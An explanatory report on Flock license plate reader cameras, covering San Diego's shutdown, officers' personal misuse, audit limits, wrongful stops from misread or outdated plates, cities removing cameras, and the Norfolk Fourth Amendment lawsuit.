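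Police defended the plate readers to the council, saying that since 2024 they had assisted in more than 600 investigations and led to more than 420 arrests. They had also helped recover at least 20 firearms and $5.8 million in stolen property, including 440 vehicles. Vehicle theft fell 20 percent between 2023 and 2024, but a one-year drop in one city can't show that the cameras caused it. The board had already noted that the other totals mean little without context. For example, police had credited the readers with helping in 11 homicide cases without stating how many homicides the city had.

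Every council member, including those who voted no, accepted that the cameras were useful. Elo-Rivera said he would not deny their effectiveness "if you are watching everyone, all the time". Campillo called scrapping them short-sighted and praised the city's use policy as one of the strongest. San Diego deleted plate data after 30 days, while the county sheriff kept it for a year and nearby Escondido for two.

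The day after the 5-3 vote, two supporters, council leaders Joe LaCava and Kent Lee, asked police to consider other vendors, according to Axios' *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance* (2025).

### The search for the victim's car

Support for the cameras eroded during 2026. In June, Marx and Hargrove (2026), in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, reported that a man had spent a month in jail for a crime he did not commit after police misinterpreted a plate-reader hit. On 13 October, council member Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras, announced that he wanted to end the contract because he feared the data could help federal immigration enforcement. McWhinney (2026), in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, reported that his change of mind gave opponents a majority. On 21 October, the council's Budget and Government Efficiency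 Committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract.

On 12 November, Voice of San Diego published *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026). Internal affairs, the unit that investigates police misconduct, had been looking into an allegation that an officer became sexually involved with a woman he met on a domestic violence call. In August 2025, its investigators arranged a search of the plate-reader data for both her car and his personal one.

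The department itself ran the search on the officer, although some of the coverage that followed gave the impression that he had used the cameras to track the woman. The department said internal affairs had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations, each based on a specific allegation, and that its policy allowed this.

The department had a serious matter to investigate, since an officer who begins a relationship with a victim he met on duty may be exploiting her. But the search for the woman's car is harder to defend, because she was not accused of anything. The ordinance exempts technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees, such as vehicle locators, but she did not work for the city. Axios had also reported in 2025 that San Diego's rules limited access to investigations of specific crimes, which is narrower than the department's reading.

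The search also failed to show the two cars near each other. Investigators later used the patrol car's own location data to place the officer's car at the woman's home, according to The Dispute Index. That data was less intrusive because it concerned a city vehicle and a city employee, and it also worked better.

Campillo withdrew his support for the cameras the same week. He said the searches called "the entire program into question" and demanded a suspension and an audit. Council member Marni von Wilpert, who had also voted yes in 2025, asked for a pause. Their reversal gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, and Gloria announced that he would not issue one. The police union also demanded that the city stop using Flock in administrative investigations that involved no crime, and later told its members that the city had agreed.

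### The vote and the shutdown

LaCava moved the annual review forward from December to 16 November because of the report. After several hours of testimony, nearly all of it against Flock, the council voted 7-0, with two members absent, to rescind permission for the plate readers. It also voted 5-2 to rescind permission for the streetlight cameras, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a repost of an NBC 7 report. Dozens of other police surveillance technologies remained authorised.

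Of the members who switched, Whitburn cited worry about federal agents, while Campillo and von Wilpert cited the conduct of the city's own police. No new evidence had appeared that the cameras were less useful than police claimed.

By noon the next day, only two administrators still had access to the system, so that they could shut it down. Police kept the plate records they had already stored as evidence, and the city arranged with Flock to delete the rest. On 20 November, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its service. Ubicquia agreed to take down the cameras at no cost to the city, with a deadline of 1 February according to *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026). San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut down a fixed network of plate readers.

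The annual vote was important because it let the council end the programme at a scheduled review by withdrawing its permission, without having to show that Flock had broken its contract. The privacy board had less influence. The council overrode its advice in 2025, and a year later acted on a news report about searches that the board's four conditions would not have prevented.

### Officers who search for personal reasons

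Elsewhere, officers have misused plate searches to find people they know. In September 2026, San Jose police fired an officer who had used his valid login to open the department's Flock system on his personal phone, locate a vehicle and send the information to his cousin, a suspect in a domestic violence case. The cousin then used the information to track down the woman who had accused him, according to Putman (2026), in *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect*.

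Milwaukee prosecutors charged a detective with felony misconduct in office and misuse of GPS after he reportedly used Flock to stalk a victim and the victim's family. Months earlier, the department had assigned him to investigate a colleague, according to Straight Arrow's *Another police officer has been charged for abusing Flock surveillance technology*.

Straight Arrow reported at least 21 cases since 2024 of officers using plate readers for personal purposes. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that also challenges plate readers in court, keeps a national count of officers who used them to track romantic partners, which has since reached 28.

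The 28 cases include only officers who were caught, so they are a minimum, and nobody knows how many more there were. The number is small compared with the thousands of agencies that have plate readers. A police chief could fairly point out that officers have misused other databases for as long as they have had them, and that Flock's log at least leaves a record. Partners and former partners are unusually easy targets because the officer already knows their plates.

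### What an audit log can catch

An audit log is useful for checking a specific suspicion. If a woman suspects that her former husband, a police officer, is following her, his department can look up every search of her plate and see who made it and when. Misuse that nobody has reported is much harder to find, because the log records what officers typed but not why they wanted the information.

In a routine audit in May, San Francisco police discovered that a regional intelligence centre had searched the city's plate data on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids. The chief cut off the centre's access, but the 299 improper searches had gone on for about a year. They made up 0.005 percent of all searches in that time, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. These figures imply roughly six million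 searches a year, or more than 16,000 a day. Nobody can read that many entries, so auditors have to rely on samples, automatic checks or both.

Police in Dunwoody, Georgia, told a council meeting in February 2026 that once a year they compare 10 percent of their searches with case numbers, according to kaburbank's *Dunwoody Officer Used Flock Cameras To Track Cop's Ex-Wife During Divorce*, a resident's blog. If the sample is random, it has a 90 percent chance of missing an officer's only improper search, but only about a 12 percent chance of missing all 20 if the officer makes that many. Sampling should therefore work reasonably well against obsessive tracking and badly against a single lookup like the one that could have exposed the woman in San Jose. Even a sampled search may be many months old by the time it is reviewed, and the reviewer still has to recognise it as improper.

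The reason field is the weakest part of the log. The Washington researchers found that reviewers learn almost nothing from an entry such as "investigation." San Diego police issued orders in 2024 and 2025 specifying what officers had to enter with each Flock search, so that auditors could confirm that the access was proper. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) goes further and recommends that the software block any search without a traceable incident number.

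A required case number would stop idle or careless searches and give the auditor something to check. But a dishonest officer can enter the number of a real, unrelated case. To catch this, the auditor has to open the case file and see whether the plate is connected to it, which takes far longer than checking that the number exists. Flock's promised case code will have the same limitation unless the software can compare the plate with the case file.

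Alerts for unusual activity can help catch a different kind of misuse. Dunwoody police said Flock's system warns them of potentially concerning searches between their yearly audits. A rule that flags repeated searches for one plate could expose an officer who checks on a former girlfriend every night. It would also flag a detective legitimately following a suspect, so someone has to look into each alert. An officer could still avoid being flagged by searching less often.

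The choice of reviewer matters as much as the software. The case of the Milwaukee detective shows that the person a department trusts to investigate misconduct may be committing it. The San Diego board recommends an auditor who is independent of the staff being inspected and, in most cases, not a supervisor. It also warns departments to check whether a problem has occurred elsewhere before dismissing it as isolated.

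In August 2026, along with the case code and the shorter retention period, Flock decided to make its audit tool mandatory for customers. This should help in places like Sedro-Woolley, where police had never run an audit report. Flock can require departments to have the tool, but getting police chiefs to act on its findings is much harder. The ACLU criticised Flock's approach, and its Santa Cruz chapter had already opposed plate readers from any vendor.

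San Diego's internal affairs searches would probably have passed all of these checks. The investigators had authorised access, a real case and a reason they were willing to defend. An auditor who compared the log with the department's own reading of its policy would have found nothing wrong. The council learned of the searches only because a reporter wrote about them.

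## Plymouth, Minnesota, and wrongful stops from misread plates

Unlike the San Diego searches, in which investigators chose which cars to look up, a plate-reader alert can send police after a driver nobody chose. On 28 June 2026 police in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, surrounded the car of Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, and his wife because police cameras had matched its plate to one on a hot list. Feder's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* is the fullest account of the stop. It is a victim's account, but it quotes the police report, which supports the main facts.

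### A lost plate listed as stolen

Jaguar Land Rover lends reviewers cars, many with New Jersey manufacturer plates that begin with 34 and end with DTM. Only the two middle digits differ, and New Jersey prints them much smaller than the other characters.

One of these plates, 34 03 DTM, went missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The hot-list entry that followed omitted the small digits, giving the plate as 34 DTM, and wrongly described it as stolen rather than lost. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* traces the entry to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, correcting Feder's first account, which had named the city's police.

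Feder was testing a $155,000 Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. Plymouth's Flock cameras read the five large characters, missed the small ones and matched the car to the entry. Police received alerts for days but kept losing the car because Feder parked it in his garage. That Sunday, a camera recorded it entering a Kohl's parking lot. Officers took up positions and waited for the couple to come out.

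Feder had reversed about two feet when four police cars boxed him in. He writes that officers with their hands on their guns shouted at him to get out, and a drone flew overhead. They patted him down and questioned his wife separately. Then they ran the car's vehicle identification number, which came back clean, but still believed the plates were stolen.

One officer showed Feder the alert on his phone. It included a close-up of the plate in which the small 10 was legible. The stop ended only after Feder reached someone at Jaguar Land Rover, who spoke to the officer for about ten minutes and explained which plate was missing. It had lasted about an hour.

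The police could have caught the error before the stop by comparing the photograph with the hot-list entry, since the car's plate had seven characters and the listed plate had five. Feder's account mentions no call to California beforehand, though a call alone might not have helped, because the sheriff's department would presumably have confirmed that 34 DTM was still listed as stolen.

The officer told Feder that police had been tracking four other cars with the same type of plate around Minnesota that week. He advised Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there, since police in the next town might stop him too. Soon afterwards, an officer in Nebraska pulled over another car reviewer, Tim Esterdahl, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. Esterdahl had read Feder's story and could explain the alert. Jalopnik reports that the stop still took an hour, partly because the car had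 never been sold and the officer's computer had no record of its identification number.

Flock's chief communications officer, Joshua Thomas, told Feder that the software "correctly read what it was supposed to read". He said a person had entered 34 DTM and the software found those characters. The first mistake was human, as Thomas said, but the software then treated a partial match as a full match without warning the officers. Flock's checks on the issuing state and on low-confidence readings would probably not have helped, because the state was correct and the large characters were easy to read. Thomas accepted that the company could improve how it handles partial matches.

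### The council's vote and the unplugged cameras

Plymouth approved plate readers in 2023 and had 16 by September 2026, when the council considered their future. According to Feder's *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (2026), which relies on a reader who attended the meeting, Police Chief Eric Fadden brought a slide about the stop in case someone raised it, and someone did. Fadden also said his department no longer shared its plate data with other police. It had shared the data with about 36 departments until it learned of immigration searches in counties further north.

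On 22 September the council voted 6-1 to stop using the cameras. Kelley (2026) reports in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras* that members cited data privacy and falling public trust in Flock, reasons that had little to do with the wrongful stop. Council member Joel Spoonheim said the cameras could save lives when used by Plymouth's own officers, but he worried about people elsewhere accessing the data. Mayor Jeffry Wosje, the one dissenter, said the choice was between keeping residents safe and "the bad PR that Flock has".

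Plymouth officers, using the city's own cameras, had surrounded Feder's car. The error was in information the city received, so a ban on sharing its data with outsiders would not have prevented the stop. The stop did bring Plymouth national attention, though, which probably contributed to the loss of trust.

The next morning, Fadden's department suspended its officers' Flock accounts and told the company about the decision. A formal cancellation letter then went out by mail and email. Feder (2026) reports in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract. Flock Ignored It* that the department heard from its local Flock representative but not from the company's headquarters or lawyers. After more than a week, Fadden told his staff to disconnect the cameras' power cords to be sure they were not recording. The city could not dispose of the cameras because Flock owns them, and they were still on their poles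 a month after the vote.

### Where the errors come from

The software can misread a character. In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2, which matched his pickup to a stolen vehicle. During the resulting stop, a police dog attacked him. He received a $35,000 settlement, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

A plate reader can also get the state wrong. Each state issues its own plate numbers, so an innocent driver may have the same number as a stolen car from another state, and a camera that reads every character correctly can still match the wrong car. Flock says its cameras identify the state correctly more than 97 percent of the time. Some states also repeat a number on different types of plate. According to an Illinois police manual cited in Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*,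 a search of the FBI's files ignores the plate type, so a trailer's plate can set off an alert meant for a car. Red Banyan is a public relations firm that advises technology companies, but its page presents the numbers more carefully than most of the news coverage does.

Sometimes the camera reads a plate correctly but the hot list is wrong, as with 34 DTM, and a more accurate camera would not prevent the stop. In Colorado, a county clerk entering a warrant confused Kyle Dausman's plate with a similar one, and police have stopped him repeatedly since. Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops* reports that his local police could not take him off the list because it belongs to a state database.

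A listing that was correct when police made it can also go out of date. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined alerts from readers in police cars during August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read a listed plate correctly but found that the car was not stolen. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in the same two months, so about a third of the alerts with one of these two outcomes were wrong.

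Many of the plates had stayed on the list after police recovered the car, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, so officers were in some cases investigating the lawful owner. The department replied that other police forces and vehicle owners were slow to clear their records. 404 Media wrote that police pulled over all 161 drivers, but the inspector general's audit recorded only that officers had investigated. The audit also found that the department did not fully document what officers did after an alert.

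The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* attributes the 161 flags to Flock, which seems wrong. Flock's cameras in Los Angeles were on poles, while Axon and Motorola supplied the ones in police cars. A city that replaces Flock with a competitor but keeps the same hot lists should expect the same mistakes.

Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. Hugo Parra, the San Diego man who spent a month in jail, was riding in a friend's car that roughly matched the description of one used in an attempted carjacking at gunpoint. The Flock image placed him five miles from the scene, and his lawsuit argues that its time stamp should have shown police it was a different car, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026). 404 Media reports that another driver spent 13 days in jail because she owned a black Dodge Durango, the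 kind of vehicle police had searched Flock for after a fatal hit-and-run. Searches by vehicle description need no plate, so a confirmation rule written for plates would not cover them.

Red Banyan reports that the Institute for Justice has found at least 27 innocent drivers whom police stopped at gunpoint or jailed after plate-reader errors. Machine error explained only about a third of these cases. Most of the others came from outdated records or from officers who acted on an alert without checking it. The institute relies largely on cases that reached the news, so the true number is probably higher. The proportions may also differ, because a misread plate makes a better news story about AI than an outdated record does.

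### How a rare error can produce most of the alerts

Most alerts can be wrong even if the cameras read most plates correctly, because police are looking for very few of the cars that pass.

In a hypothetical example, cameras read a million plates, 100 of which belong to cars on a hot list. The software catches 90 of these but also misreads 200 innocent plates as plates on the list. Police receive 290 alerts, of which 200, or 69 percent, are wrong, even though the software has wrongly flagged only about one innocent car in 5,000.

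Most misreads never become alerts, because the mistaken number also has to be on a hot list. If the software in this example misread 7 percent of plates, it would get about 70,000 wrong, and only one in 350 of those would have to match a listed plate to produce the 200 false alerts. A longer hot list makes a false match more likely, and when a town uses a national list, few of the added cars will ever drive through the town.

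Alerts in the example are still useful, because they raise a car's chance of being listed from one in 10,000 to nearly one in three. That is a good reason for a dispatcher to look at the photograph, but not for police to surround someone. For nine in ten alerts to be right, the number of false ones would have to fall from 200 to 10, a twentyfold improvement that no city could expect from adjusting its cameras.

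### Roseville's count

The police department in Roseville, a city near Sacramento, reports that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024, or 71 percent, were misreads. The other 416 were correct. The department received about two alerts a day, and a correct one about every two days.

The software made ordinary mistakes, such as reading a 9 as an 8 or a 1 as a 4. It misread one resident's plate at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor wrote that her staff had memorised the plate. In April 2025 another supervisor complained to Flock about a week in which only one of 17 flagged plates had been correct.

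Flock replied that Roseville's installation was unusual. The city had older equipment, mounted its cameras higher and farther from the road than Flock recommends, and photographed only the rear of each car. That may well have increased misreads, but the hypothetical example shows that even a good installation could produce mostly wrong alerts. Roseville also has not published the total number of plates its cameras read, and without it no one can calculate how often they fail. Flock's explanation is also less convincing because the city had been raising the problem for years.

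The department says none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. It requires a dispatcher to compare the photograph with the hot-list entry and call the agency that listed the plate. Officers who find the car must then read its plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. They may stop the driver only after the department confirms that the criminal matter is still open.

Checking the photograph catches misreads, and calling the other agency catches old entries if that agency's records are up to date. Roseville's procedure would probably have protected Feder too, if the dispatcher had noticed two small digits. It might not have protected Dausman, whose plate matched a real warrant for someone else.

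State laws in Montana, Virginia, Washington and Kentucky require officers to verify alerts, according to Red Banyan, while California leaves this to departments. Los Angeles has a verification policy, but 404 Media reports that officers often did not follow it. They also tended to treat an alert as the start of a high-risk stop, in which they call for backup, a supervisor and air support and order the driver out of the car. This makes a wrong alert much more dangerous there than in Roseville.

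Verification also takes staff, which small departments may not have. Sheriff Wayne Seiberlich of Isanti County, Minnesota, has three deputies to cover 452 square miles. He decided not to continue with Flock cameras after a free trial of eight. He told reporters that he found no faults in the trial but that the volume of alerts was overwhelming, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota cities pull back on Flock cameras amid public pushback*.

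### What Flock's accuracy figures measure

Flock has published several accuracy figures, and they measure different things. It advertises that its cameras capture more than 98 percent of passing plates and read more than 96 percent of characters correctly, both under what it calls optimal conditions. Red Banyan reports that the company said in a lawsuit that its cameras accurately capture 93 percent of plates. Flock gives the same figure in FOX 9's *Flock camera backlash*, while Jalopnik cites a claim of 99 percent.

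Some of these numbers may describe the same performance. If mistakes fall at random, software that reads 99 percent of characters correctly will get about 93 percent of seven-character plates entirely right, while software that reads 96 percent correctly will get only about 75 percent. A system with 96 percent character accuracy could still get 93 percent of plates right if its mistakes were concentrated on dirty and blurred plates, but Roseville's single-character errors don't fit that pattern.

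Nobody outside Flock can settle the question, because the company has not published its test method. IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment, says Flock would not sell it cameras even when it offered to pay full price.

Jalopnik correctly calculates that even at 99 percent accuracy, 20 billion scans a month would produce 200 million mistakes, but nearly all of them would match nothing and lead to no alert. The most useful figure for a city is the share of alerts that are correct, and Flock does not publish it. Any department that records what happens after each alert could calculate it, as Roseville did.

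### Cameras that stayed up or came back

Like Plymouth, Verona, Wisconsin, found it hard to get rid of its cameras. After the council voted to stop using them, the city spent weeks asking Flock to take down three of them. 404 Media's *Flock Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment* draws on emails in which Flock told city staff not to remove the cameras. One Flock employee was unsure whether the company could switch them off remotely. The city covered the cameras with black trash bags until Flock collected them.

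Dayton, Ohio, also bagged its cameras. Police there did not know whether the cameras were still active, and the city seemed unsure whether it was allowed to take them down, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*. Unlike an account setting, a bag lets residents see that a camera can't record them.

Grass Valley, California, took down its Flock cameras soon after announcing that it would end its contract. Residents then noticed a utility crew installing replacements, and police disconnected at least two. Flock told CBS News that the city had removed the cameras before Flock finished processing the cancellation, so the company's automated maintenance system classified the missing cameras as equipment failures and ordered replacements. Flock then cancelled those orders.

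Flock also reinstalled cameras in Dayton, Minnesota (not Dayton, Ohio), after officials there took them down. In *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged*, Feder (2026) describes finding a contractor on a ladder beside a main road in Plymouth on 4 November, replacing one of the unplugged cameras with a larger one. The contractor said that Flock had hired him and that the old camera was "broken". Fadden had not known about the work and sent staff to the site.

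Flock's explanation for Grass Valley would also fit Plymouth, since an unplugged camera looks like a failed one from a distance. It plausibly describes a badly run process, and there is no evidence that anyone at Flock decided to defy the council. But Grass Valley had removed its cameras almost at once, whereas Plymouth had notified the company six weeks earlier and followed up with a formal letter. Flock can evidently act faster, since it disconnected San Diego's service within four days of the vote there.

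## Norfolk and the question of whether plate tracking needs a warrant

Two drivers in and around Norfolk, Virginia, have challenged the city's plate readers in court, whereas opponents in Mountain View, San Diego and Plymouth had to win over a city council. The drivers argue that the city searches everyone who drives there without the warrant the Constitution normally requires.

Norfolk police decided in 2022 to rent 20 Flock cameras. By January 2023 the order had grown to 172, the most of any Virginia jurisdiction, at $2,500 each a year. Police later added three more working cameras and gained access to 43 owned by others, such as Home Depot and Lowe's stores. *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) takes these figures from the court record. Soyfer and Frommer represent the two drivers, but the city has not disputed most of the facts. In four weeks of spring 2025 the city's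 cameras recorded about 41 million passing vehicles. Police Chief Mark Talbot told the council in 2023 that it would be "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without encountering a camera.

### The rulings in Virginia's courts

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, which a judge grants if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Norfolk officers have never had to get one to look up a plate. If a judge later decides they should have, the judge can suppress the results, which stops prosecutors from using them.

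In *Commonwealth v. Bell* (2024), Judge Jamilah LeCruise of the Norfolk Circuit Court suppressed Flock photographs of the car that Jawon Bell was driving, along with an incriminating statement he had made. Both sides acknowledged that whether police needed a warrant was a new question. LeCruise reasoned that police need a warrant to put a GPS tracker on a car, and that a network covering the whole city and storing what it records is "akin to a GPS device", according to Government Technology's *Virginia judge rejects ALPR evidence without warrant*.

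In a one-page ruling that relied on *Bell*, a trial court soon suppressed plate data that a Norfolk officer had searched to show that Ronnie Church had a guilty mind, EFF reported. On 14 October 2025 the Virginia Court of Appeals reversed that ruling, holding that police needed no warrant because the system "simply took pictures" of Church's car on public roads, according to Flock Safety's *Flock applauds Virginia Court of Appeals ruling affirming constitutionality of LPR cameras* (2025). The opinion is unpublished, which gives it less force as a precedent. The same court also ruled against a defendant named Robinson, who had challenged a search of Norfolk's cameras, according to Stop Flock's *Photos from License Plate Camera Didn't Violate Fourth Amendment*, a summary of a Virginia Lawyers Weekly article.

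Flock said the *Church* decision removed the only adverse ruling in the country, but that was no longer true a year later.

### From one sighting to a mosaic

Since the 1960s, courts have generally treated police conduct as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A single photograph of a car on a public road does not meet that test. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police had followed a car using a radio beeper hidden in a container inside it. The Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, because anyone could have watched them. But it left open whether "dragnet type" practices would call for a different rule.

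*United States v. Jones* (2012) tested that rule on long-term tracking, after police used a GPS device to follow a man's car for 28 days. The Court ruled that this was a search because officers had physically attached the device to his property, a reason that would not help a driver photographed from a pole. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions about privacy. Four of them reasoned that people do not expect police to record a car's every movement for weeks, because police could rarely have done so before such devices existed.

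*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) dealt with tracking that involved no physical intrusion. Police had obtained 127 days of location records, 12,898 points in all, from a suspect's phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, and the Norfolk drivers now rely on its reasons. The records could reveal a person's family, religious and political ties, obtaining them cost far less than following someone, and they let police look back at the movements of people nobody had suspected at the time. The Court added that it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

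The idea behind these cases, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, is that collecting enough observations can amount to a search even if each observation was lawful. A car parked outside a clinic on one Tuesday reveals little, but the same car there every Tuesday suggests that the driver is a patient. It is hard to decide how many observations are enough, and an officer has to know that before looking.

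Judges in Virginia's federal courts must also follow *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company to fly planes with powerful cameras, which photographed around 90 percent of the city for about 12 hours a day. People appeared as blurred dots, and the company kept the images for 45 days. A closely divided Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, held that police conducted a search when they opened those records. The planes did not fly at night, and analysts needed other information to identify the dots, but the majority thought the images could still reveal people's habits.

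The Norfolk drivers argue that 175 cameras and a searchable archive produce the same kind of record from the ground.

### Two drivers and 799 sightings

Lee Schmidt, a retired Navy serviceman, lives in Norfolk. Crystal Arrington, who lives in neighbouring Portsmouth, runs a home-healthcare business and drives clients to appointments. They sued over Norfolk's plate readers in October 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, and Chief Judge Mark Davis allowed the case to proceed the following February. He let them challenge the collection and storage of the photographs but not searches of the database, because police had never looked up either driver's plate.

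During the lawsuit, the city handed over its camera data from 19 February to early July 2025. The city's expert, Valentin Estevez, then calculated the daily averages and gaps.

| | Schmidt | Arrington |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings by Norfolk's own cameras | 475 | 324 |
| Sightings by all Flock cameras in the region | 526 | 849 |
| Average sightings a day, Norfolk's cameras | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of days with any sighting that had three or more | about 75% | about 73% |
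| Average time between sightings | 47.5 minutes | 49.5 minutes |
| Average distance between sightings | 3.5 miles | 2.5 miles |

Norfolk argued that its cameras capture scattered points on a map and do not trace a journey. The cameras stand in 75 clusters, some with four cameras at one intersection, in a city with more than 1,700 miles of road, or roughly one cluster for every 23 miles. They do not record where a driver parked or slept, or where a car goes after it passes. The city also argued that photographs nobody looks at do not track anyone.

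On 27 January 2026, Davis ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. He accepted that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements but found that Norfolk's cameras do not capture anything close to the whole. The phone records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 location points a day, 30 to 50 times as many as the cameras collected. Schmidt's and Arrington's vehicles were also among the 5 percent that the cameras recorded most, so most drivers are recorded less often. Davis compared the system to laying a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it over one of the Baltimore images.

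Soyfer and Frommer respond that Davis counted hours when nobody was driving. In their example, cameras record a commuter twice, 15 minutes apart, on the way to work and twice, 15 minutes apart, on the way home eight and a half hours later. The three gaps average three hours, but the two during the drives are 15 minutes each. People drive for only about an hour a day, so three sightings in that hour come close to the 4.2 location points an hour in the *Carpenter* phone records.

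The correction about the gaps is fair. The comparison with phones is less fair, because it treats a phone's records as useless when its owner isn't moving. A stationary phone can show where someone spent the night, which a camera at an intersection usually cannot.

Andrew Wheeler, a crime analyst who testified for the drivers, analysed one day's records, in which Flock cameras captured Arrington's car 14 times. One camera recorded it heading into her father's neighbourhood, and about an hour later another recorded it heading out. Wheeler inferred that she had visited her father, and how long she had stayed. Estevez called such conclusions speculative, and Wheeler agreed that they were not certain. The photographs would look the same if Arrington had stopped at a nearby shop instead. But police can find out where a suspect's parents live, and a visit repeated every week would leave much less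 doubt. Wheeler also identified Schmidt's regular trips to his supermarket.

The drivers' other expert, the mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, measured the network without relying on either driver's data. He simulated more than 15,000 realistic trips within Norfolk and found that 79 percent passed at least one camera. In 55 percent of the trips, the car passed cameras at two or more points, so police could infer part of the route. The police chief's remark and the city's small percentage of road can therefore both be accurate, because the cameras are on the roads that carry the most traffic.

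Higdon-Topaz then considered someone who regularly makes six different trips and put the chance that police could reconstruct at least one of them at 99.4 percent. That is close to what six independent trips would give, but real trips are not independent, because most begin or end at home. Cameras may record nearly every trip by someone who lives beside one and very few by someone on a quiet street without one. The study is therefore better evidence of how much the network can reveal about some drivers than of how much it reveals about a typical one.

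Davis replied that modelling a likely route differs greatly from recording an actual one. He also rejected what he called a jigsaw theory, under which collecting plate data would count as a search whenever the data could help police complete a picture using other sources. If officers have to watch a house or interview neighbours to fill the gaps, he reasoned, that work, rather than the cameras, reveals the person's life. This is a reasonable limit, since almost any piece of evidence can contribute to a picture. But Baltimore's analysts also had to fill gaps with other sources, including plate readers.

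Norfolk's other arguments are weaker. State law cut storage to 21 days in July 2025, but *Carpenter* held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, and officers can download plate data before it expires. Drivers must display their plates in public, but the car in *Jones* was also in public view, and five justices still thought that long-term tracking invaded the driver's privacy.

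Davis limited his decision to the cameras Norfolk has now. He wrote that surveillance by plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but in Norfolk the answer was "not today". He noted that a city with a camera at every corner might be different. He didn't set a threshold, so police departments don't know how many cameras would make a network unconstitutional. Norfolk officials have repeatedly asked for more.

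### Where the appeal stands

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit on 25 February 2026, and the court had apparently not ruled by late November. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a brief the group filed with EFF in support of the challenge, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also supports the drivers. In the trial court, the U.S. Department of Justice supported Norfolk in its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2025).

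Much depends on how the judges read their own Baltimore decision. Davis asked whether the cameras catalogue all, or nearly all, of a person's movements. Soyfer and Frommer point out that the Baltimore majority distinguished short-term tracking from prolonged tracking that can reveal "intimate details through habits and patterns". The wording gives them a good case, but the facts favour the city, because Baltimore's planes could follow a car from one street to the next, while Norfolk's cameras record a car only when it passes one of them.

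The Supreme Court changed the legal background to the appeal on 29 June 2026, when it held 6-3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search by obtaining about two hours of a man's location data from Google. The government had argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. The majority answered that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities and saw no precedent for applying the Fourth Amendment only when police go "too far", according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

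That helps the Norfolk drivers, because Davis's ruling depended on how much the cameras recorded, but it does not settle their case. Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, indoors and outdoors, to within roughly 20 metres. Two hours of that would produce about 60 points, while Norfolk's cameras took nearly three weeks to record Schmidt's car that often, always on a public road. The Fourth Circuit could follow *Chatrie* for phones and still apply *Knotts* to cars.

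Other federal judges have since split on the question. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma suppressed a deputy's warrantless search that had returned more than fifty sightings of one car in several states over a month. The deputy had no apparent reason for the search except the car's California plate. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and described plate data as a snapshot of a car at one moment (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Flock expects an appeals court to overturn Hill's ruling. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than Schmidt's average, so the number of sightings alone cannot explain why Hill and Davis reached opposite results. The cases differ in that the Oklahoma deputy had actually looked up the driver and could see sightings in other states.

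### What a warrant would change

LeCruise's ruling and the residents' lawsuit would lead to different remedies. LeCruise objected to police getting plate data without a warrant, so under her approach the cameras could keep recording, but detectives would need a warrant to look up a car. Schmidt and Arrington object to the recording itself. No warrant could authorise that, because a judge would have to find probable cause against every driver in Norfolk. If they win on that claim, the city might have to shut down or redesign the network.

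Requiring a warrant for each search would make some investigations harder. Detectives often use plate data early in a case, when they have a description of a car but no suspect and may not be able to show probable cause. Emergencies would be less of a problem, since the law already lets police act without a warrant when waiting would put someone in danger.

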